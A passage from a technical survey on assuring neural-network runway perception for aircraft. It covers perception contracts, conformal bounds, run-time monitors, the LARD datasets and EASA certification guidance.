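A tester who varied one factor at a time from the nominal condition could find the glare by moving the sun, but would miss the region where sunlight lets the system work in an otherwise dim scene. A simple operating limit such as "ambient light of at least 0.6" would also be unsuitable, because it allows the glare and excludes dim conditions in which the system works. The map is therefore a good starting point for an operational design domain, although someone would first have to convert the simulator's light settings into quantities an aircraft can measure.

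Li and colleagues checked the map with further simulations. All 30 random landings in the accepted lighting met the specification, which on its own rules out only failure rates above about 10%. Of ten landings in the lighting that DaRePC had removed, eight failed. The other two could succeed because DaRePC removes any lighting in which it cannot establish safety, even if some landings there are safe. With so few runs, the true failure rate in the removed lighting could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

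For a larger starting box, 30 m long and 40 m high, DaRePC instead returned a counterexample, a group of starting positions and lighting conditions from which it calculated that the aircraft would leave the safe region. All 30 simulated landings from that group failed.

### How many samples a conformance figure needs

Conformance is supposed to hold in every case, but sampling can only estimate how often it holds. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the gap between the measured share and the true one. If ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ the acceptable risk that the true share is lower still, the number of samples needed is

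n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

They chose a gap of 1% and a risk of 0.1%:

n = ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) = 6.908 / 0.0002 ≈ 34,500

They rounded this up to 40,000 samples. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than increasing precision. Cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.01%, raises the requirement only to about 46,000.

By this formula, a measured conformance of 92.4% implies a true conformance of at least 91.4%, above the 90% target. But the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, and DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. The effect is probably small with 40,000 samples and a simple regression, and a fresh test set would remove the doubt.

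The 30 simulated landings are close to a fresh test. They produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 29,590, or 98.6%, lay inside the contract. Each landing uses about 1,000 estimates, so an average of about 14 per landing fell outside it. If such misses were independent, the chance of a landing without any would be about one in a million.

Li and colleagues proved that the aircraft lands safely if every estimate stays within the contract. A single estimate outside the contract makes the theorem inapplicable, and a typical landing has about 14. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the computed reachable set, although it stayed within the safe region. They did not prove that the aircraft lands safely in the accepted lighting, or even that it does so 90% of the time.

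The landings still succeeded, probably because isolated errors barely move an aircraft. But the conformance figure is the same whether 14 misses are scattered over an approach or occur in a row just before touchdown. If misses were independent, about 99.999% of estimates would have to conform for a landing to have a 99% chance of no misses in its 1,000 estimates.

Researchers also choose the conformance target, and a lower target makes the proof easier because the contract has to cover less of the software's behavior. In a second study, of a drone that flies through gates, the perception software was so sensitive to its surroundings that Li and colleagues set the target at 70%. After 23 refinements, DaRePC accepted a contract with 72.4% conformance. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 in the removed conditions failed. The map of good and bad conditions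 was clearly useful there too, but the proof alone is weak evidence of safety because it leaves out more than a quarter of the sampled estimates.

### The probability that TaxiNet fails

Instead of requiring every error to stay within a bound, one can calculate how likely the errors are to cause a failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in 2023. They divided crosstrack error into five bands and heading error into three, then counted how often the network put each of 11,108 labelled images into the right band. For headings, the result was:

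| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state, and a simple controller commands a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, so the standard tool PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A 30-step calculation took less than a tenth of a second, and a larger network would not have made it slower.

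An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight has a 27% chance of an unnecessary right turn, mostly because the network so often misclassifies a straight heading as left. The turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right, where it has a 3.7% chance of a command to turn right again, which breaks the 35° limit. The probability of failure within two steps is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. This figure is not a failure rate for a real aircraft, because the model is coarse and each command changes the heading by a whole band of about 23°.

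The percentages are estimates too. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probability, but it could handle only four steps within a two-hour limit. In calculating those intervals, they ignored misreadings that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%.

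A more serious problem is that the model draws each error afresh. Real errors can persist from image to image, for instance under a low sun, and those are the most harmful. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* partly corrects this by splitting the images into bright and dark groups. TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The study built a separate model for each group and joined two stretches of 20 steps:

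| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

These figures assume at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight. The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Pooling amounts to redrawing the light at random for every image, but darkness persists from one image to the next.

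The study also bounds the probability of failure when the light changes in an unknown order. If each stretch, bright or dark, has a failure probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a condition where the same limit applies to the next stretch, the failure probability over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 2%, the bound for ten stretches is about 18%. The bound covers only the conditions that an expert has listed and supplied images for, and within the dark group it still treats errors as independent from one image to the next.

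### Which errors the aircraft can tolerate

Both methods described so far start from the network's measured errors. In their work on generating assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead started from the safety limits and worked backwards through the controller and the equations of motion to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. Their analysis needs neither images nor a network.

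Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centreline and points between about 12° and 35° to the right. The network sorts position and heading into three bands each, so it can return nine combinations. Three are harmless because the controller still turns left, as it should. In these, the network reports both correctly, misreports only the position as central, or misreports only the heading as straight. The other six combinations lead to failure.

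A developer can use such a list to test a network more fairly, by not counting mistakes that have no consequences. Boeing, the industry partner, was using the lists to help write requirements for the network, but they don't show that TaxiNet meets those requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues say a formal proof of that is infeasible because it would need a model of the camera and its surroundings.

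One proposal is to use the derived assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when a sequence of estimates becomes dangerous. For the three-band model, the monitor has only seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. It doesn't need the aircraft's true position as an input, because in the model the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes from its known starting point. A gust of wind or a skidding tyre would make the aircraft's actual path differ from the one the model predicts. The monitor would also intervene often. As the run gets longer, the probability that it stops the aircraft approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

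### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a simpler way to turn measured errors into a bound. An engineer measures the network's error on 99 images that were not used in training and sorts the errors by size. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th of the original 99 errors. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. Keeping the 99 images out of training also avoids the problem of fitting and testing on the same data.

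*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies conformal prediction to the box that a detector draws around a runway. The study, mainly by researchers at Airbus, enlarges the box so that it contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 70%. The method splits the permitted 30% failure rate equally among the box's four sides, allowing 7.5% for each.

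Before enlargement, the two detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, but only about 1 on a stricter measure that also requires the box to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side raised the stricter score to between 53 and 57. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, slightly more than guaranteed, because dividing the allowed failure rate among the four sides is cautious.

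A detector that cuts off part of the runway in one image out of four is still not good enough for landing. The 70% level was a choice, and a higher one would require larger boxes, which would make the later steps less precise. The guarantee also applies to each image separately, so it has the same problem as the 98.6% figure when an approach uses a thousand images.

One solution is to treat a whole landing as a single case. Engineers could record the largest amount by which any estimate in each landing exceeds the contract, then widen the contract by the largest excess seen. After 19 landings, this gives a 95% chance that every estimate in a new landing conforms, as the safety theorem requires, even if errors within a landing are closely related. But a thousand images from one landing then count as one sample, so demonstrating a failure probability of one in a million would take about a million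 landings.

A single bound for all states is also looser than necessary, since perception errors vary with the aircraft's position. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calculate a separate bound for each part of the state space. On a standard benchmark where a car has to climb a hill, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that depend only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a search for the division of the state space that gives the tightest bounds. Such bounds could replace the regression step in DaRePC.

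### Using the bound during operation

A perception contract starts from the true state, which is unknown in flight. During operation, engineers therefore need the reverse, a set of true states that could have produced the current estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) showed that a controller can use a learned set of this kind. Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used one to correct a car's cruise control. If the network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 m away, but in fog the true distance could be anything from 22 to 33 m, the controller uses 22 m.

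Tests in the CARLA driving simulator covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the real network, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and increased the average driving time by 2.8%.

In the remaining 12 runs, the true state lay outside the learned set at some point. The set had contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. Miao and colleagues expect any method that learns the set from data to have the same problem. Incomplete conformance can have serious consequences, because here the misses coincided with real failures, whereas the aircraft in the landing study did not fail despite its misses.

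Applying this method to a runway would take more than new data. The method picks the riskiest possible state and assumes that an action that is safe there is safe in every less risky state. That assumption works for distance, since braking too early does little harm, but not for steering if the aircraft could be on either side of the centreline. A hard left turn is the correct action for an aircraft 1.4 m to the right of the centreline, but would take one that is 1.3 m to the left over Boeing's limit.

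In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate a new error bound for each image, following a method from satellite navigation. Their landing system estimates the aircraft's pose from key points on the runway, and the network also outputs an uncertainty for each point. They use these uncertainties to calculate a protection level, a limit on the pose error that holds with a stated probability even if a faulty point has escaped detection. If the protection level exceeds the largest safe error, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

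Four runway corners supply eight image coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two pieces of information for checking whether the corners agree with one another. A fault that shifts all four corners exactly as aircraft motion would passes this check, so the protection level would be infinite without some restriction on possible faults. Bruvik and colleagues restrict the faults to a fixed list and assume that ordinary errors follow a normal distribution. A detector that mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway could move every corner at once, and the protection level would cover this only if that fault were on the list.

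### When flights differ from the samples

All the measured bounds depend on where the samples came from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution in service is the same as the one used to build the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images never changes and that their 11,108 images are independent draws from it. The runway-detection study lists the need for calibration and test conditions to match as a limitation.

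An average can hide a dangerous condition even when the distribution is right. The landing contract's 92.4% figure would be the same if the contract never held in one twentieth of the accepted lighting and held 97.3% of the time in the rest. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by mapping conformance separately for each part of the lighting range.

The share of images taken in new conditions limits how far those conditions can lower a bound's overall coverage. Suppose a conformal bound holds for 90% of images, and then a tenth of the images in service come from a kind of light missing from the calibration data. If the bound always fails in that light, overall coverage drops to 81%, though coverage is zero for a flight that takes place entirely in that light.

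The controller can also change the distribution, because it decides which states the aircraft visits. In the landing study, this raised conformance from 92.4% on the random samples to 98.6% in the simulated landings, but it could also lower conformance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this effect for learned models of a system's motion. Its method updates the controller in small steps and limits how far each update can shift the distribution, so that the error bound can be widened enough to remain valid. The method does not account for changes that the controller doesn't cause, such as a change in the weather.

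*ATOM-CBF* (2025) handles unfamiliar images by widening the allowed error in real time as the network becomes less certain. It needs no advance knowledge of the new conditions, whereas earlier methods with guarantees needed either fresh labelled data or a known limit on the change. But its assurance is empirical, and it depends on the network becoming less certain when it is wrong. A painted strip that looks like a centreline might cause an error without lowering the network's certainty. Li and colleagues suggest detecting changed conditions in flight, which would at least show when the aircraft's contract may no longer apply.

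Their published landing results cover only changes in light. They also analysed fog and rain but left those results out for lack of space, and they had not yet tested the method on real hardware. Tyre marks and other runways would be easy to add, because sampling doesn't require a formula for them or more samples. But if a particular pattern of rubber appears in 1% of the samples, the contract can fail on all of those samples and still reach 99% conformance.

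## Real runway images and monitoring in flight

An error bound measured from samples holds only for flights that resemble those samples, and most of the samples described so far came from simulators. Real images can show how well simulation results apply to real runways, but they cannot cover every condition either. Several groups have therefore built monitors that check the perception software while it runs and flag estimates that look wrong.

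### What the LARD datasets contain

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) published *LARD*, a public dataset of runway images for landing, made mostly with Google Earth. They defined an approach cone, the set of camera positions and angles that occur in a normal landing, by giving a range for each of six numbers. A script picks points in the cone, and Google Earth Studio draws the view from each. Someone marks each runway's four corners once, by latitude and longitude, and projection then gives their pixel positions in every image of that runway.

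The team also took frames from videos of real landings, usually filmed from the cockpit, and marked the runway corners by hand. The first release had 103 of these frames, and the dataset now has more than 1,800. Because the videos do not record the camera's position, the frames can be used to test whether a network finds the runway, but not how many metres its position estimate is off.

*LARD 2.0* widens the sources and tightens the definition:

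| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 14,433 for training, 2,221 for testing | About 110,000 |
| Image sources | Google Earth | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Airports in the synthetic images | 16 for training, 40 for testing | 260, half for training and half for testing |
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the start of the runway |
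| Angle to the side of the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Conditions | Clear daylight | Clear weather |

Both versions also limit the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. In the newer version, the permitted roll shrinks from 30° at long range to 10° within 2.5 km of the runway. It is easier to check whether an approach lies inside such a domain than whether it fits a phrase like "normal landing conditions". On a standard 3° path, the newer domain ends about 31 m above the runway, so these images provide no evidence about touchdown or taxiing.

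The definition is much less detailed about the scene. Both versions exclude bad weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot render it, and neither sets a range for rubber deposits or worn paint. Satellite photographs show whatever rubber was on the runway that day. But *LARD 2.0* discarded images with heavily degraded or missing markings, treating these as faults in the map imagery, although some of those runways may really have had worn paint.

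### Detectors on unseen runways and real images

Most studies of these datasets report average precision (AP). A detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws. Accepting boxes with lower scores finds more runways but also lets in more false boxes. AP is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, averaged over the range from finding few runways to finding all of them. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (IoU) reaches a threshold, and the main score averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A perfect detector scores 100. AP is not a failure rate, so a score of 60 does not mean that the detector misses 40% of runways.

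At airports missing from its training data, a detector in *LARD 2.0* scored 96.7 at the 0.5 threshold and 69.7 on the main score. It found nearly all the runways, but many of its boxes fitted loosely. These test images were synthetic too.

The dataset also labels runways in a band just outside the domain, where at least one position or angle value exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. The same detector, trained only on runways inside the domain, still found 57% of those in the band. A detection therefore does not show that the aircraft is inside the domain. Checking that in flight requires a position estimate from another instrument, because the domain is defined by positions and angles.

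Real images are harder. *YOLO-RWY* (2024) presents a detector that trained only on LARD's synthetic images. Its real test images fall into ordinary landings and edge cases, which include difficult weather and light:

| Test images | AP, images reduced to 640 pixels | AP, images reduced to 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Real, ordinary | 61.1 | 74.4 |
| Real, edge cases | 41.3 | 51.7 |

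The second column uses the same network without retraining. Larger images almost close the score gap between synthetic and ordinary real images, which means that shrinking the images caused much of it. Most of the gap for edge cases remains. Further training that included the ordinary real images raised the edge-case score from 41.3 to 57.9, though the training data contained none of the edge cases.

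The study also shows why it is risky to choose a design by its synthetic scores. It tested eight add-on modules meant to help a standard detector focus on relevant parts of the image. Five of them left the score on synthetic images about the same or slightly better but lowered it on every set of real images. A developer with only synthetic test images could have chosen one of those five.

### Images recorded in flight

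Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, report results separately for day and night. Their real images come from an aircraft that used cameras and sensors to record landings at US airports. They trained detectors on 1,000 real daytime images, on 10,000 X-Plane images (half of them at night), or on both. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night-time images from eight airports that were not in any training set.

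| Training images | AP by day | AP at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with an added term that aligns real and synthetic features | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained only on real daytime images loses almost three quarters of its score at night, when lights outline the runway and most of the runway's texture disappears. Training on synthetic night images recovers much of the loss without any real night images. But Chigot and colleagues give no night scores for detectors trained on synthetic daytime images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the night scenes and how much from using 199 airports instead of 19. Even the best night score is well below the daytime score.

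In this study, training on X-Plane images alone worked about as well as training on real ones, whereas in *LARD 2.0* detectors trained only on X-Plane did badly on images from other sources. Chigot and colleagues suggest that their detector's earlier training on a large set of ordinary photographs helped it with real runways. The two studies also used different detectors and test images, so neither result shows conclusively how well X-Plane images represent those from a real camera.

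The video for the object classifier that Elboher and colleagues verified came from Airbus's ATTOL project, which ended in 2020 and aimed to automate taxiing, take-off and landing. They report a single accuracy figure for the classifier, not broken down by light or weather. This study and the one by Chigot and colleagues measure recognition in recorded images, but not how far an aircraft strays when it steers by the network's estimates. Other developers have tested landing systems in flight or in simulators, but *LARD 2.0* notes that such work typically relies on private data or a single simulator.

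### Run-time assurance for taxiing

Run-time assurance treats the perception network as untrusted and surrounds it with software that is easier to verify. If a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, the system switches to a safe alternative. The 2021 version of ASTM's standard for this design in unmanned aircraft requires a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions, among other parts.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the standard's 2017 version to taxiing. The demonstration, by Collins Aerospace and its partners, used Boeing's taxiing platform. It estimates the crosstrack error in three ways that do not involve the network:

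| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline from edges and patterns | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If the other two are unavailable |

Another monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the training data, which helps determine when the system can resume after an intervention. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. From formal specifications, the team generated this manager and the software that chooses between monitors, along with a proof of correctness. The proof covers the switching logic but not the accuracy of the sensors.

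The decision depends on where the aircraft would come to rest. An aircraft that is 0.6 m from the centreline, points 5° outwards and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s. It drifts another 1.1 m sideways while stopping, past Boeing's 1.5 m limit. From 2.5 m/s, it needs only 3.1 m and stops 0.9 m from the centreline. Slowing down early therefore gives the network more time to recover before the system has to halt.

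To provoke failures, the team ran one network at 4 pm after training it only on morning images, and another at noon after training it only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These are demonstrations of individual runs, and Cofer's presentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

The monitors can also fail. A steady error of 0.05 metres per second in the GPS velocity adds up to 1.5 m in 30 seconds. The system corrects this drift by resetting the GPS position with the computer-vision estimate, but that estimate depends on the same painted line as the network. On some runways, Cofer's design would encounter a side strip that an edge detector, like the network, could mistake for a centreline. The reset would then pass the mistake to the GPS monitor.

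Cofer raises the more general problem of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that this design needs assured monitors with trusted inputs, but that many monitors that detect unfamiliar images are themselves built with machine learning. Such a monitor needs much the same kind of evidence as the network it checks.

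### Checking that the corners fit one runway

An aircraft on approach can use the runway's known shape as a check. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four runway corners and to predict a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. In its usual form, the training loss for one coordinate with error e is

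e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

A larger σ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is smallest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict a larger σ for the kinds of image where its errors are larger.

The system then finds the aircraft pose that best fits the detected corners, calculates where the runway's real corners would appear from that pose, and measures the differences between the detected and calculated positions. It divides each difference by its σ, squares the results and adds them up to get a score. If the score is too high, no pose fits the corners well, and the system flags the image. Like the protection levels of Bruvik and colleagues, the method comes from satellite navigation.

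A simplified version of the check can be worked by hand. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels looks along a runway 40 m wide, with the near end 400 m ahead and the far end 2,000 m ahead. The near end should be 100 pixels wide in the image and the far end 20. This version uses only the corners' horizontal positions, with σ equal to 1 pixel for each, and assumes that only the aircraft's sideways position and heading are unknown. Small changes in these two unknowns move both near corners together and both far corners together, leaving the width of each end unchanged, so the check compares the two measured widths with their known values.

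If the network puts the far right corner 6 pixels too far right, the predicted far end is 26 pixels wide. The best pose leaves each far corner off by 3 pixels, so the score is 3² + 3² = 18.

Four measurements and two unknowns leave two degrees of freedom, as in the full problem. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, a good image then scores above t with probability e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.21 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

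| Error in the detected corners | Score | Result | Error in the estimated pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far right corner 6 pixels to the right | 18 | Flagged | 1.5 m, 0.21° |
| Both far corners 6 pixels to the right | 0 | Accepted | 3 m, 0.43° |
| All four corners 6 pixels to the right | 0 | Accepted | 0 m, 0.34° |

The check accepts the largest pose error in the table, because both far corners moved together and the runway kept its proper shape. Choosing the wrong one of two identical parallel runways would also give a score of zero, although the position error would equal the distance between them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens as the errors of different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

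They tested the check by moving the far corners in every validation image to where points 184 m away along the runway would appear, which imitates a common mistake of the network. A plot shows the altered images' scores clearly separate from those of the unaltered ones, but the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates and does not show how small a shift the check could detect.

The false-alarm rate depends on the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found them slightly too small and suggest increasing each by about 20%. Without that correction, every score is about 1.44 times too high, and a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives about 4%. At 30 images a second, even a 1% rate would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. A rate of one in a million images would mean one false alarm about every nine hours, but the threshold would have to rise to 27.6, and the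 corner that was 6 pixels off would pass.

The network's average corner error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on its design. But the validation images were a random part of LARD's training set, which has only 32 runways, so the network had almost certainly trained on other images of the same runways. On an unfamiliar runway, it could predict both the corners and the uncertainties less accurately. Valentin and colleagues call for further tests on real images.

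### Inspecting the network's internal features

A network can output precise runway corners with high confidence even when the image contains no runway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) look for signs of such cases in the network's internal calculations, which European guidance lists among the things to monitor.

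Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. These numbers mean little individually, so the team used an algorithm that rewrites each description as a combination of at most eight patterns, which they call atoms, from a learned dictionary of 512. One atom might respond to threshold markings and another to the grainy texture of a particular map service.

They then sorted the atoms by how evenly each appears across images from X-Plane, Google Earth, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. They classed the more evenly distributed half as content, meaning features of the runway scene itself, and the rest as style. Content atoms account for 82% of the network's reliance on atoms when it calculates the corner positions.

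That percentage is weak evidence that the network is good. A second version, which was not pretrained on other images, had almost the same percentage (80%), but its median error on the test set was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues point out that the measure cannot explain this difference in accuracy.

The monitor checks which atoms are active in an image and estimates the probability that the network has what it needs. This probability is low by default, and each active atom on the monitor's list can only raise it. In the highlighted version, the list has 34 atoms, 78% of them content atoms. The test compared crops containing the runway with crops that contained none of its corners. The monitor ranked a random runway crop above a random crop without corners 96% of the time (an AUROC of 0.96).

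The detection rate depends on where the alarm threshold is set, so this figure does not give it. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, an alarm threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the runway crops would catch only about 56% of the other crops. The test is also easy, because a crop with no corners differs much more from a normal image than a crop with glare on the runway's threshold markings does.

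The monitor checks whether runway features are present, so it would probably miss an error in their position. For a typical approach, errors above 2 pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path. The median error is 1.9 pixels, just below that level, although Valentin and colleagues consider it usually acceptable. A parallel runway would also activate the correct atoms. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images, and the team had to paint a small coloured square in the corner of those images to show which runway the network should use.

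Sorting atoms by image source can also fail. If all four sources share something irrelevant, such as clear skies, the method counts it as content, and the monitor could then treat a blue sky as evidence of a runway.

### What "right or flagged" requires

A developer who adds a monitor no longer has to argue that the network's estimates are accurate enough throughout the operational design domain. The developer argues instead that every estimate is either accurate enough or flagged, and that the aircraft stays safe after a flag. The network may then fail under a pattern of shadow or tire rubber that nobody thought to test, as long as the monitor catches the failure in time.

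If the network makes a dangerous error in one landing in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such error in 100, an undetected dangerous error occurs in one landing in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of these errors requires testing it on 299 independent errors and having it flag all of them, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Collecting that many errors from real flights would take about 300,000 landings. Falsification in a simulator can find errors much faster, but a monitor that catches simulated errors may still miss real ones. The errors also have to be varied, because moving the far corners by 184 m in a thousand images tests only one kind of mistake.

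Combining monitors helps if they miss different errors. Satellite navigation could reveal that the camera has locked on to a parallel runway, which neither the corner check nor the feature monitor would detect. Two monitors that use the same image may miss the same error, so multiplying their separate miss rates could make the system look much safer than it is.

The claim also has to limit false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every image would satisfy "right or flagged" but make the system useless. During taxiing, the fallback is to stop, but a stationary aircraft can block a runway, so Cofer's design tries to avoid unnecessary halts. A landing aircraft cannot stop, so it has to switch to other instruments, hand over to a pilot or abandon the approach. Ducoffe and colleagues note that existing automatic landing systems are expensive to install and maintain, so an airport where camera-based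 landing would be most useful may not have one. Glare that affects the camera may also affect the pilot, and it may still be there on the next attempt. The fallback plan therefore needs another runway, another source of guidance or enough fuel to wait for the light to change.

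## What aviation regulators ask to be shown about operating conditions

Before a runway perception system can enter service, its developer has to convince an aviation regulator that it works in its stated operating conditions. The established rules for airborne software don't fit neural networks well, and regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out what evidence to require instead.

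### Why DO-178C fits neural networks badly

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software that both European and US regulators accept. Developers who follow it write detailed requirements, link each one to the code that implements it, and link the code back to the requirements. The amount of evidence they need depends on an assurance level, which runs from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety.

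The links let a reviewer check code by reading it. If the taxiing system has to halt when the crosstrack error exceeds 1.5 m, the reviewer can find the line that makes the comparison and check the number. But no particular weight in TaxiNet implements a requirement that the estimate be within 0.5 m of the truth when the aircraft's shadow is in view. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret individual weights, and that a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written requirements.

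Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. In ordinary software, an untested line may handle a case that nobody checked. A network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A stricter measure would require each ReLU to be on in at least one test and off in another. In principle, two images could achieve that for all 32 ReLUs in TinyTaxiNet, although the ReLUs have up to about 4.3 billion (2³²) combinations of on and off.

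DO-178C states that testing cannot show the absence of errors, so developers have to combine it with reviews and analysis. Reviewers can learn much less from a network's weights than from ordinary code, so verification depends more on the tests and the data used in them.

### The domain and the data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance on this than its US counterpart. The main document is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or act under a person's supervision.

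Developers have to list the parameters of the operational design domain and their ranges. The range of one parameter may depend on another, and the list can include properties of the camera, such as blur from vibration. Experts then review the list for errors and omissions. For computer vision, EASA accepts that developers will have to describe some parameters in words instead of numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the framework for giving limited guidance on turning a system's operating conditions into a domain for its network. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues had proposed starting from the kinds of data an application uses instead of from scenarios.

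The data have to be complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the domain, and representative data match the distribution of conditions in service. These aims can conflict. If the sun is low and straight ahead on one landing in 1,000, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten such cases, too few to test that condition properly. A developer can add more of these images and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as Moss and colleagues did for landing approaches.

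EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. It adds that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement, and that nobody can list every possible background in an image. EASA's joint work with Daedalean, a company developing camera-based landing guidance, suggests another method, which uses a function to estimate how likely it is that a set of images comes from the domain. The developer has to show that this function gives high probabilities for images from inside the domain and low ones for images from outside. The second of the two reports from this work is Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*.

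Test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate. This is a problem for most of the runway evidence because nearly all closed-loop results come from simulators.

### Stability, robustness and formal methods

EASA distinguishes the trained model's stability from its robustness. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and the developer must verify it throughout the domain. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as fog and snow, images from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause errors.

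Developers also have to test performance over all pairs of domain parameters. Six parameters with ten levels each give 1,500 pairs of values. Each run covers 15 of these pairs, so a well-chosen set of not many more than 100 runs could include them all. However, if a pair is tested in only one run, that run might succeed by luck.

In the concept paper, EASA calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness but considers them "limited to local evaluations" so far. This fairly describes the brightness and noise proofs around recorded images. It fits the geometric and surrogate proofs less well, because some of them cover whole ranges of aircraft positions. However, those proofs apply to a model of the camera, and none of the runway proofs covers a full operational design domain.

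EASA also describes two narrower uses of formal methods. Developers can use them to find harmful inputs and add those inputs to the training data. Developers can also use them to check that the network behaves the same after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer, and EASA expects formal methods to be necessary for this check.

The second use avoids the difficulty of specifying runway images. Suppose the conversion rounds each of TinyTaxiNet's weights by at most 0.001. A neuron in the first layer has 128 inputs between 0 and 1, so its sum changes by at most 0.128, whatever the image shows. A verifier can use such limits to calculate a limit on the change in the network's output, which holds for every possible image, including all the real ones.

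### A worked domain entry

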